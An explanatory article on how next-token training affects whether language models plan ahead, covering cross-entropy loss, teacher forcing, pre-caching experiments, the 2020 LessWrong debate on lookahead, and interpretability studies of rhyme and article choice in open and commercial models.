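# Training language models with a longer loss horizon: next-token feedback, planning and the cost of multi-step objectives

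## Training one token at a time, and the case for a longer horizon

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train large ones, such as those behind ChatGPT, mainly by next-token prediction, in which the model receives the opening of an existing text and has to give high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The idea goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 work on information theory, but the scale is recent. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) reports that Meta's LLaMA-3 models learned from about 15 trillion tokens.

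Next-token training scores each prediction by itself. Human writers often choose a sentence to prepare for one that comes much later, and critics have long doubted that a model scored one step at a time can learn to do the same. One proposed remedy is to make the score for each step cover more of the text that follows.

### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

Language models read and write text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Most developers build their list of tokens with byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. Baptista and colleagues give the example of the string "abcababc". Its most common pair is "ab", so the procedure replaces that pair with a new symbol, "d", giving "dcddc". The most common pair is then "dc", which becomes "e", giving "ede". This shortens the string from eight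 symbols to three and adds two entries to the vocabulary. For English, the same procedure expands a set of roughly a hundred characters into a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, in which most common words have their own token.

Given the start of a text, called a prefix, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities add up to one and form the next-token distribution. To produce text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the prefix and runs the model again on the longer text.

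Suppose a model is trained on the sentence "She ate an apple.", with each word and the full stop treated as one token. Training might go as follows, with "She" already given and the probabilities invented.

| What the model receives | True next token | Probability the model gives it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | ate | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| She ate | an | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| She ate an | apple | 0.40 | 0.92 |
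| She ate an apple | . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability in the third column. It is zero when the model gives the true token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The average over the four positions, here 1.96, is the cross-entropy loss. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower this average over all the training text. The penalty depends only on the true token's probability. In the third row, the model gave other tokens a total probability of 0.60, and the penalty is the same whether most of that went to "orange", which would have made a good sentence, or to "the", which would not.

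Some authors, including Baptista and colleagues, add the penalties instead of averaging them. For texts of equal length, this doesn't change which model comes out best. The sum also serves as a single score for the whole passage, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities. The product of the four token probabilities is 0.0004, which is the probability that the model assigns to the whole continuation "ate an apple." Its negative logarithm is 7.82, the sum of the last column.

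The first column of the table always holds the true text. Even if the model would have continued "She ate" with "a", the next row's prefix during training is still "She ate an". This is called teacher forcing, and Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trace it to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. When the model later generates text for a user, each new prefix contains what the model has just produced, including any mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan insist on distinguishing teacher-forced training from generation, because critics of next-token prediction often conflate them, and a fault in one need not be a fault in the other.

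### The argument of 2020

On 26 July 2020, two months after OpenAI presented its language model GPT-3, a writer using the name orthonormal published the essay *Developmental Stages of GPTs* on the forum LessWrong. It was mainly about how far the GPT series could go by growing in size alone. According to a later forum post, *10/50/90% chance of GPT-N Transformative AI?*, the thesis was that "zero more cognitive breakthroughs" might stand between GPT-3 and an AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and that GPT-6 or GPT-7 might be enough. Planning was an obvious candidate for a missing breakthrough, so the thesis needed an explanation of how planning might arise.

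orthonormal's account is short. GPT models get feedback "on one word at a time in isolation", and this makes it hard for them to learn not to paint themselves into a corner. A loss with a longer time horizon would supply "the seeds of planning", though it would also make training more expensive and more finicky. The essay attaches a caveat to the first step: a good enough distribution over next words may already prune the dead ends.

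A dead end is a partial text that looks acceptable so far but has no correct or satisfying continuation. For example, the first line of a rhyming couplet may read well but end in "month", which has no ordinary English rhyme. Similarly, a detective story may reach its last chapter with a watertight alibi for every suspect. In both cases, each word may have looked reasonable when it was written.

Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a softer case, in which novels open with a conflict, go on to a backstory and end with a resolution that draws on the backstory. The novelist has to settle the backstory before writing the opening, even though it appears later. They conjecture that a model trained on such novels by teacher forcing would introduce conflicts and backstories arbitrarily and then force contrived resolutions on them. They concede that this would be difficult to test. The model could always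 continue such a story, but the quality would suffer because no available ending would make the opening look intended.

orthonormal reasons from the training task to the behaviour of the trained model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, later defended this way of reasoning at length: work out what pressures next-word prediction exerts, and use them to predict where a model will do well and where it will fail. It is a sensible place to start. It can also mislead, because a network may acquire abilities that nobody scored directly, if those abilities happen to help with what the training does score.

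### Three claims in one argument

orthonormal's few sentences contain three claims, and the evidence for one of them may not carry over to the others. The first is that next-token training puts little pressure on a model to avoid dead ends. The second is that a longer horizon would produce planning, or at least the beginnings of it. The third is that the longer horizon comes at a price in money and in stability.

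The first claim is right that tokens are scored "in isolation" only in the sense that each token gets its own penalty. The penalties add up to the score for the whole text, as they did for the apple sentence. Baptista and colleagues derive the general result that minimising the sum over positions is the same as minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the training data's distribution over entire texts and the model's. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the model is flexible enough and training reaches the minimum, the model gives every possible next token its true probability after every prefix. Text sampled from such a model would have the same statistics as the human text it learned from, so it would run into dead ends as often as the human writers did.

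Orthonormal's caveat allows for this situation. Poets who want a rhyme seldom end a line with "month". A model that has learned this pattern will give the word a low probability there, so it benefits from the poets' planning without planning ahead itself. That may be enough for a familiar form like rhyme. It is less clear that it would be enough for a new mathematical problem, where the model has no past frequencies for which first steps fail. There the model can only get the probabilities right by working out something about what follows each step. So a "good enough distribution" may already contain lookahead, which means computing something about a later token in order to choose an earlier one.

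So the caveat is correct but does not refute the first claim. Bachmann and Nagarajan discuss a general form of the same defence of next-token prediction. By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over texts can be written as a series of next-token distributions, so some next-token predictor exists for every task, including tasks that require planning. They reply that training may still not teach a predictor everything it can represent. On this reading, orthonormal's claim is about imperfect learners. A model with limited capacity and data will get some probabilities wrong, and the question is whether the loss penalizes strongly enough the particular errors that leave it with no good way to continue.

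A better-known objection to next-token models, similar to the dead-end argument but distinct from it, is that small errors accumulate as the model generates text. If the model has a probability ε of making an error at each token, it generates L tokens without error with probability (1 − ε)^L. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of a 1 per cent error rate, at which the chance of at least one wrong token within 200 is above 86 per cent. The formula assumes that only one response is right and that any departure from it makes the response wrong. This is reasonable for copying out a long number, but much less so for writing a letter, where thousands of continuations would be acceptable.

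Even where the formula applies, it describes a failure of execution. The model may have learned a good plan and then made a mistake while carrying it out. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a program wrapped around the model could then check the output, go back and try again. But if the model enters a dead end because it never learned to predict one, its probabilities are wrong at the decisive step even when every earlier step is correct, and a wrapper that relies on those probabilities has no good plan to recover.

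In everyday use, though, models tend not to get stuck. *An Intuitive Explanation of Large Language Models*, a blog post for general readers, tries to answer a friend's question about why models that plan only one word at a time do not paint themselves into corners. Their everyday success is only weak evidence against the first claim, because ordinary prose usually leaves a way to continue. If the story requires that she ate a pear, a writer who has already put down "She ate an" can still continue with "unripe pear". A proof, or an answer with a single correct form, offers fewer ways to recover, so the claim has to be judged on tasks of this kind.

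### Two ways to lengthen the horizon

The second claim depends on what lengthening the horizon means. The loss horizon is how much of the future counts toward the score for one step. In the table above it is one token, because the penalty in each row depends only on the token that follows the prefix. A longer horizon can add further tokens to predict or the consequences of what the model itself has written.

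Developers can train the model to predict more of a fixed text from the same prefix, as in multi-token prediction, so the later targets don't depend on what the model would have written. They can also have the model write a passage, called a rollout, by continuing from its own earlier outputs, and then score the result. In a rollout, each choice the model makes affects the rest of the passage and the score.

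In the apple sentence, the first method would ask the model to predict "an", "apple" and the full stop while it can see only "She ate". To do this well, it must anticipate "apple" before it predicts the article. The second method would let the model finish the sentence itself and then reward or penalise the result, perhaps with a sequence-level reward, which is one score for the whole rollout. If the model wrote "She ate a" and then could not continue sensibly, the sentence would get a low score. Under the first method, the model's "a" would never appear in a prefix, because the training text has "an".

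Both methods could favour planning, meaning that the model chooses the present token using an internal representation of a later goal or step. Predicting further ahead rewards a model for having information about what comes later in someone else's text, while scoring rollouts rewards it for steering its own text to a good end. The latter is closer to what people usually mean by planning, and to orthonormal's separate worry about manipulation. Even if models trained on single tokens already plan, a longer horizon might still make them plan better, though the case for the extra compute would be weaker.

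The extra work also depends on the method. Predicting more of a fixed text takes additional computation on the same data, whereas the model has to generate rollouts. Baptista and colleagues note that neither pretraining on general text nor fine-tuning on a smaller, specialised set requires the model to generate anything. Reinforcement learning, the usual method for training on rollouts, requires fresh samples at every iteration because the distribution of the samples shifts whenever the parameters do. Each rollout also provides less feedback than a fixed text of the same length. Under teacher forcing, a thousand-token text yields about a thousand separate penalties, each tied to a known position. If a thousand-token rollout receives only a single reward at the end, the training procedure has to use that one number to determine which of the thousand choices led to the reward.

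## How feedback from later tokens reaches earlier steps

orthonormal's words "in isolation" describe how training scores the tokens, but not what the scores can change. In the kind of network behind the GPT models, a bad prediction of the tenth token can alter what the model computes on reading the second.

### What the sum of the penalties measures

Even without a look inside the network, the penalties are connected. In the apple sentence they added up to a score for the whole continuation. The reason is the chain rule of probability, which for a text of three tokens A, B and C, with the bar read as "given", takes the form

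p(A, B, C) = p(A) × p(B | A) × p(C | A, B).

The identity is exact for text of any length, so replacing the separate penalties with a single penalty for the entire text would give the same training loss.

The correct probability of a next token is the total probability of all the continuations that begin with it. Suppose that after "She ate", "an apple" has a probability of 0.04, "an orange" 0.03, and everything else that starts with "an" another 0.03, so "an" has a probability of 0.10. A predictor that gives 0.10 for the right reasons has in effect estimated how often people eat things whose names start with a vowel, before any such name has appeared. A program that looked ahead explicitly, by listing every continuation and adding up the probabilities of those that start with "an", would get the same figure. In this sense, a perfect next-token predictor already accounts for every possible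 continuation, including the dead ends.

It follows that drawing each token at random from the model's distribution is the same as drawing a whole text from its distribution over texts, as a commenter points out in the discussion of *goal oriented cognition in a single forward pass*. Always taking the most probable token, however, can miss a more probable text. If "a" has a probability of 0.50 after "She ate", but no word has more than 0.05 after "She ate a", then no two-word continuation starting with "a" has a probability above 0.025. "An apple" is more probable at 0.04, but a program that picks the most probable token at each step never finds it because it has already chosen "a".

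Training does not always get a network to the correct probabilities. For example, Bachmann and Nagarajan constructed a path-finding task on which it fails to do so.

### From the third token back to the first

GPT models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token it has read, and revises these lists in a series of layers. The final state at each position is used to predict the next token. Within each layer, attention lets each position take in a weighted mixture of the states at earlier positions, but never at later ones. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. To find it, the training program works backwards from the loss through every intermediate number that contributed to it. These include hidden states at earlier positions, so the loss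 on a later token also affects how the model learns to compute those earlier states.

Take the prefix "She ate an", after which the model gives "apple" a probability of 0.40. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that each position computes a single number, h₁ at "She", h₂ at "ate" and h₃ at "an". Suppose also that attention at the third position mixes them into a score for "apple":

s = 0.1 h₁ + 0.7 h₂ + 0.2 h₃.

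The slope of the penalty with respect to s, with the scores of all other tokens held fixed, is the probability of the true token minus one, or −0.60. Multiplying by the attention weights gives slopes of −0.06 for h₁, −0.42 for h₂ and −0.12 for h₃. The largest correction is to h₂, the number computed at "ate", one step before the poor prediction. Training will change the parameters so that h₂ is larger when the model reads "ate". In a real model, h₂ might represent that a food will be mentioned soon. Training would increase it even if it did not help predict "an", the token that followed "ate".

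A real transformer has many layers and thousands of numbers per position, and its gradients also adjust the attention weights. The pattern of influence is the same:

| Computation at | Penalty for "ate" | Penalty for "an" | Penalty for "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | direct | through attention | through attention |
| ate | none | direct | through attention |
| an | none | none | direct |

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the total gradient as a sum over this table. They treat each position i as having its own copy of the parameters, θᵢ, and add up the gradients of each loss ℓⱼ with respect to each θᵢ where j ≥ i. The terms with j > i, which lie off the table's diagonal, are the feedback from later tokens.

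This feedback can change what the model computes at an earlier position, but not which token appears there. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes two channels that carry information between positions during generation: attention, and the chosen token, which becomes the next input. In teacher-forced training, the token channel carries no gradient because the data supplies the token. If the model would have continued "She ate" with "a" but the data has a different word, the loss doesn't measure what would have followed "a".

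In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, janus (2023) calls the training "consequence-blind" because the training text does not depend on anything the model does. janus adds that this assumption fails once models train on text that AI systems wrote. While it holds, training gives a model no incentive to favour an improbable token to make the following ones easier to predict. Losses on later tokens reward the model for preparing to predict the text, but do not train it to influence what the text says.

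### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

The gradient from later losses might be too weak to matter. Researchers had already found that the hidden state at one position often contains information about tokens several places ahead, and Wu and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is pre-caching, in which the model computes something that doesn't help with the current prediction because it will help with later ones. The second is what they call breadcrumbs, in which whatever helps most with the current prediction also happens to help with later ones, without any pressure on the model to make it do so.

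To separate the two, the paper trains models without the off-diagonal terms, which it calls myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier hidden states through attention, but during training it reads a detached copy, so a later loss cannot change the computation that produced them. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one. If breadcrumbs are the full explanation, the gap should be close to zero.

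Wu and colleagues first built a task in which computing ahead should help. At each of 64 positions, the model receives a random number xₙ and a coin flip that comes up heads with probability p. On tails, it only has to return xₙ. On heads, it has to return the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding positions. The sine of a number can therefore only be needed at later positions. A two-layer transformer can compute each sine when the number arrives and add up the ten results later, or it can wait and try to compute all ten sines at once in its last layer. The table gives each model's loss divided by p.

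| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26, so the myopic models learned little and, at p = 1, nothing. To check how the ordinary models succeeded, Wu and colleagues fitted linear probes, which are simple formulas for estimating a given quantity from the hidden state. After the first layer, the state held the sine of the current number but no earlier sines, which appeared only after the second layer. This held even at p = 0.01, where there is a 90 per cent chance that none of the next ten positions will need the result. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to pre-cache, but it was designed to make pre-caching nearly unavoidable, so it doesn't show how common pre-caching is in language.

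The language experiment used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a cross-entropy loss of 3.28 and the myopic model 3.40. This gap of 0.12 means the myopic model gave the true token about 11 per cent less probability, as a geometric average. A baseline that could see only the current token, called a transformer bigram, scored 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of seeing the earlier text, although losses on later tokens had not influenced how it learned to process that text. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage, where it could use all its capacity to predict the next token, but did worse after that.

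Wu and colleagues also trained a model to predict the next token while reading its past states from the finished ordinary model. This model didn't have to prepare for later tokens, yet it scored 3.26, only 0.02 better than the ordinary model, so preparing for later tokens barely harms GPT-2's next-token predictions. They read these results as favouring breadcrumbs. That is fair for models of this size, but 64-token passages are too short to test whether a model might benefit from preparing for tokens hundreds of positions later.

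Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, larger models lost more performance under myopic training, and the researchers judge pre-caching no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. Training the larger models from scratch would have needed more data, so all the Pythia runs started from models that had already finished ordinary training. The myopic runs therefore had to retrain models that may have come to rely on pre-caching, and part of the larger models' greater loss of performance could reflect how hard they are to retrain in one short run.

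The gap between ordinary and myopic training was much wider on arithmetic than on prose. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit number, an ordinary GPT-2 was right 99 per cent of the time and a myopic one 26 per cent. Padding the inputs with extra zeros helped the ordinary model, presumably because it used those positions for intermediate calculations. The same padding cut the myopic model's accuracy on five-digit by five-digit products from 39 to 5 per cent. The zeros are trivial to predict, so myopic training doesn't teach the model to do useful computation at those positions.

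### Follow-ups from 2026

Later tokens can also influence earlier steps through shared parameters, even under myopic training. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so if it learns a feature because of a loss at position 50, it will also compute that feature at position 5. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call this circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They split the gradient for any feature at a given position into a direct part from the next token, a pre-cached part that comes back through attention, and a shared part that bypasses that position.

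They applied this split to a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, and the direct part was statistically indistinguishable from zero for these squares. The pre-cached and shared parts were both positive, so the model still represented these squares, though less accurately than the ones that did affect the next legal moves. A small myopia gap therefore doesn't show that a model computes only what it needs to predict the next token.

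Rofin and colleagues found a far larger gap on language than Wu and colleagues had. They trained tiny models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and the myopic models reached a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for the ordinary ones. The models could learn parts of speech and grammatical relations without pre-caching, but a feature that tracked a passage's position in the story depended on it. A gap of 0.76 in tiny models is hard to reconcile with the idea that pre-caching matters mainly at scale. However, the two studies used different texts and blocked the gradient differently. Wu and colleagues let each loss train the parameters that read earlier states, whereas Rofin and colleagues cut the gradient one step later in the computation, which blocked those parameters too. This stricter blocking may account for some of the difference.

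Pre-caching can prepare a model for later tokens without forecasting particular words. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, Rofin and colleagues switched off individual features and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. The features that mattered mostly for later predictions contributed less than others to a linear readout of the tokens up to five places ahead. Many of them involved code or formal structure. Keeping track of an open bracket, for example, is useful preparation even if the model can't predict what the brackets will contain. Rofin and colleagues call the result strong evidence that lookahead in language models comes from breadcrumbs, but it covers only lookahead that a linear readout can detect in one trained model.

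If each hidden state has to help predict both the next token and later ones, the two uses may compete. A commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that, because capacity is limited, a model can do better overall by losing a little accuracy on one token to gain more on a later one. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested the idea by giving each token two processing steps, one that stores information for later positions and one that predicts the next token. This design had a lower loss than a standard transformer at every size tested, from 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters, and the gap widened from 0.042 to 0.068 as the models grew.

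Some of that advantage comes from the additional computation, which makes a training step take up to twice as long. Monea and colleagues therefore trained a control that also used two steps per token but didn't give them separate roles. The advantage over this control was about 0.02 at every size. So competition between present and future does measurable harm, but the part of the advantage that grew with scale came from the extra computation, not the separation.

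None of these experiments used a model larger than 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. Only one directly compared the two kinds of feedback during ordinary training. In that comparison, on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, Wu and colleagues found that the gradient from the immediate loss was consistently larger than the gradient from all later losses together. This may not hold for larger models.

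### The 2020 dispute over lookahead

In 2020, before any of these experiments, readers of orthonormal's essay debated whether next-token training would lead a model to look ahead. In a follow-up essay on LessWrong, John Maxwell argued that it would. His example is a poem in rhyming couplets about cheeses that has reached the words "Cheddar is". A decent model will favour "orange", which is very hard to rhyme. The poem's author wrote "marigold" and rhymed it with "old".

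Maxwell compared an ordinary GPT with one assisted by beam search, a procedure that extends several partial continuations at once and keeps only the most probable. Beam search would find many good ways to continue from "marigold" and few from "orange", so the assisted model would give "marigold" a higher probability. The training text favours "marigold" too, so each update towards the true word also moves the model towards whatever internal computation would imitate the search. Maxwell worried that a model might develop a general ability to search internally, which he and others call mesa-optimization, and then use it for other purposes. He acknowledged that the model might find it easier to learn which words rhyme easily.

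David Krueger, then posting as capybaralet, objected that GPT-3 learns only to match the probability of the next token given the earlier ones. A predictor that already knows this probability can't improve it by examining possible futures, because the average of its later estimates must equal its present one. The writer nostalgebraist agreed, adding that people write to tell readers something they could not have guessed, and that a model often doesn't know who is writing or for whom. On this view, even an excellent forecast of the next few words will soon diverge from the real text, so "orange" may not be a bad guess.

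Maxwell replied that a perfect predictor gains nothing from lookahead "or anything else", but that he meant the imperfect predictors that exist during training. Lookahead helps these if it slightly improves their distribution over the next word, even if its forecast is inaccurate.

Krueger's argument shows that there is no point in adding a search to an optimal predictor, but the predictor may still search internally. The network has to compute the right probabilities somehow, and Krueger granted that doing so efficiently in one pass might involve something like beam search. The "an" example illustrates this on a small scale, since the correct probability of 0.10 depends on nouns that have not yet appeared.

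nostalgebraist's argument sets a limit on how far ahead it is worth looking in ordinary prose. The limit is looser where the future is more constrained, as in a proof, a chess game or a rhyme, and a model can benefit from anticipating one property of a later word, such as its sound, without anticipating the word. The recent finding by Xu et al. (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, that precise planning is short-sighted even when models reason step by step in writing, fits a limit of this kind better than a complete absence of lookahead.

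Maxwell is right that the perfect predictor is the wrong benchmark for a model in training. He shows that an incentive for lookahead exists, but not that training will find a search procedure. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and nostalgebraist doubted that the small gains from such a procedure would justify the parameters it would need. The pre-caching experiments support Maxwell only in part. They confirm that transformers learn computations whose benefit comes later, but the sine task requires processing numbers the model has already seen, not comparing possible futures. Maxwell's mechanism also differs from pre-caching because the penalty on "marigold" comes from the immediate next-token loss, so it would encourage lookahead even in a myopic model.

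Beam search is also a flawed stand-in for lookahead. If a model samples many continuations from its own distribution and counts their first words, it only recovers its original next-token probabilities, however bad those are. Beam search gives a different answer only because it discards the less probable continuations, which favours words that lead to predictable text, whether or not people write them. Maxwell recognised this problem, noting that human writing is full of surprises. He proposed measuring whether a GPT model gives real text a higher probability with beam search than without it. A positive result would show that the model had left some useful lookahead undone. A negative result would be ambiguous, because the model could already be looking ahead or beam search could be a poor way of doing so.

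## Evidence that models trained on next tokens plan ahead

Researchers can now look inside trained models for the kind of lookahead that Maxwell predicted. Several have used his test case, rhyme, because the first line of a couplet determines how the second should end but leaves the words before that ending open. If a model prepares for the rhyme, doing so should affect those words.

### What counts as evidence

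Linear probes are the easiest way to look for planning. If a probe can read a later token from the current hidden state, the state contains information about that token, but the model may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but the model doesn't need a plan to continue the series.

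To test whether a model uses information in its hidden state about a later token, researchers change the state and let the model continue writing. In activation patching, they replace the state with one recorded while the model read a different text. In steering, they add a fixed vector that pushes the state in a chosen direction, for example towards a different rhyme. If the later token changes to match, the state helped to cause it. Hanna and Ameisen call this forward planning. They also require backward planning, in which the state shapes the words before that token so that they lead up to it. Forward planning can occur without backward planning. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from naming the city, but it would write "is" next either way. Only backward planning could keep a model out of a dead end, because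 it lets the later word affect the choice of earlier ones.

One of Hanna and Ameisen's experiments shows that a probe can predict a later word from hidden states that have little effect on it. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, a probe on the last token of the request predicted the animal fairly well, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced the hidden states at that token, in every layer, with those from a request that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the output switched to that other animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and the original animal usually stayed. The sentences themselves also showed little sign that the models were preparing for a particular animal. One introduced "a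 small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many other animals.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The simplest case of planning in English is choosing between "a" and "an". A model that has read "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" if the word after the article will be "accountant" and with "a" if it will be "bookkeeper". The choice depends only on the first sound of that word, so the model has to look just one word past the article. The reward is immediate, as with Maxwell's "marigold", so even myopic training would encourage this lookahead.

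Hanna and Ameisen tested this on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 required "a" and 105 required "an". A model that ignored the upcoming noun and assigned each article a probability equal to its frequency in this set would have a loss of 0.26 when the correct article was "a" and 1.47 when it was "an", or 0.54 on average. A model that always knew the noun could bring both losses close to zero, so looking ahead reduces the loss mainly when the correct article is "an".

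The models tested, all from Alibaba's open Qwen-3 family, each recognised more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for "a". The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a", so they got none of the "an" cases right. Performance on "an" rose through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and passed 80 per cent at 14 billion.

To see how the larger models did it, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break part of a layer's computation into many features, each ideally representing one concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is", and they fed into other features that promoted "an". When "an" was the correct article, switching off such features made it less likely. When a model wrongly preferred "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, but boosting random features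 did not help. The boost also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that they had the beginnings of the same mechanism.

The feature for "accountant" must raise the probability of "an" mostly through intermediate steps, not directly by resembling the model's internal code for "an". When Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while freezing all the others, the effect was much weaker. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that explanation is less plausible for a second task, in which the model completes a sentence such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" and has to choose "is" or "are" before it gives the number.

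On this task, the 8-billion model and larger ones always chose the right verb, whereas smaller ones mostly failed when the answer was "is". After choosing the wrong verb, the smaller models still got the subtraction right and wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". Their choice of verb had left no next word that was both correct and grammatical, even though they could work out the number that determined the right verb. When the researchers forced the wrong verb on the 14- and 32-billion models, these often changed the number to fit the grammar, and so got the subtraction wrong.

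Even at this size, the models can't look one word ahead in every task. In a Spanish version of the test, they had to choose "el" or "la" before a noun, and no model recognised more than 60 per cent of the "la" cases. Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features in this task, and changing them had little effect. They suspect that Qwen-3 is weaker in Spanish.

### The rabbit and the carrot

The best-known evidence of planning over a longer distance comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. Asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used a more elaborate kind of transcoder to examine the newline token that ends the first line. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active there, before the model had written any of the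 six words that lead up to the rhyme.

They then suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The rhyme word changed, and the words "like a starving" no longer appeared before it. The "rabbit" features had been promoting features for comparisons, which help produce phrases such as "like a". This result meets the stricter test, backward planning.

The researchers also injected features for words that the model had no reason to plan. They injected "rabbit" or "green" at the newline in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases, even when the word didn't rhyme. For example, after a first line that ended in "gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". A similar intervention at other tokens in the carrot poem had no effect.

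The 70 per cent figure measures how reliably the model follows a plan the researchers inserted, not how often it makes one itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they could not tell whether their tool had missed the others or the model had sometimes written without a plan. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because Anthropic does not release the model's parameters.

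### Rhyme in open models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) developed a test that needs less compute and applied it to 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten groups of rhyming words, they collected 85 first lines for finding the steering directions and 20 for testing. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged the hidden states over lines with each ending and added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages at a single token. In one test, the first line ended in "a bird's wing" and Gemma 2 9B continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which departs from the unsteered line four words before the rhyme.

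Maar and colleagues tested more systematically whether the earlier words lead up to the rhyme. They deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. Without the first line, nothing indicates that the text should rhyme, yet all 23 models produced a word from the original rhyme group more often than chance. The topic may account for some of this, because a first line ending in "night" can lead to a second line about darkness, which might end in "light" anyway. Topic is a less likely explanation for the steered couplets, where the first line still ended with the old rhyme. After steering, the models supplied words with the new rhyme about as often as they had supplied words with the old one in unsteered couplets.

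Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion. They steered Qwen-3 models at the end of the first line by weakening the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 60 per cent for ordinary rhymes in the 14-billion-parameter model. Steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, but these changes didn't seem to make the new rhyme more likely. With steering still on, the model was as likely to produce it when completing the original line as when completing the line written under steering.

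Their account of the mechanism explains how a model can rhyme without much planning. Qwen-3 does little to prepare for the rhyme when it begins the second line. Near the end of that line, it activates features that signal the line is almost over. These make it attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it has to match. It can then pick a word that fits both the sound and the text so far.

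Hanna and Ameisen's test may have missed weaker planning. If a model can still see the first line and is being steered towards a rhyme, it may find a rhyming word after almost any line, which would hide differences between the lines. Maar and colleagues removed both influences before the model produced the last word, so their test detects preparation better. The studies agree more closely on when preparation happens. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect in four couplets to two attention heads, the components that decide which earlier positions to read. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affected the choice of words only near its end. This suggests that Gemma prepares over a few words, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to represent a particular word before it started the line.

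Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether open models keep the rhyme at the newline, as Haiku does. For 14 models, with 100 samples each, they patched in hidden states from a first line with a different ending, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the second line took on the new rhyme. The table gives the percentages for seven of the models.

| Model | Patched at the last word of the first line | Patched at the newline |
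|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3 1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3 27B relied on the rhyme information it held at the newline. None of the models missing from the table exceeded 7 per cent at that position. Ma and Rui found that in Gemma-3 27B this information moves from the last word to the newline at about layer 30 of 62, mostly through five attention heads. Their probes could also read the coming rhyme at the newline in Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B, so those models held the information there without relying on it.

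The table doesn't show how many of the 14 models plan. Patching the last word of the first line amounts to changing how that line ended, so high numbers in that column show only that the model has access to the rhyme sound, which it could look up at the last moment. Low numbers in the newline column don't rule out planning, because a model can prepare for the rhyme while reading it directly from the last word. Maar and colleagues mostly steered at that word, and the earlier part of the second line still changed. Their tests at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, so the two studies' results are consistent about where the rhyme is stored.

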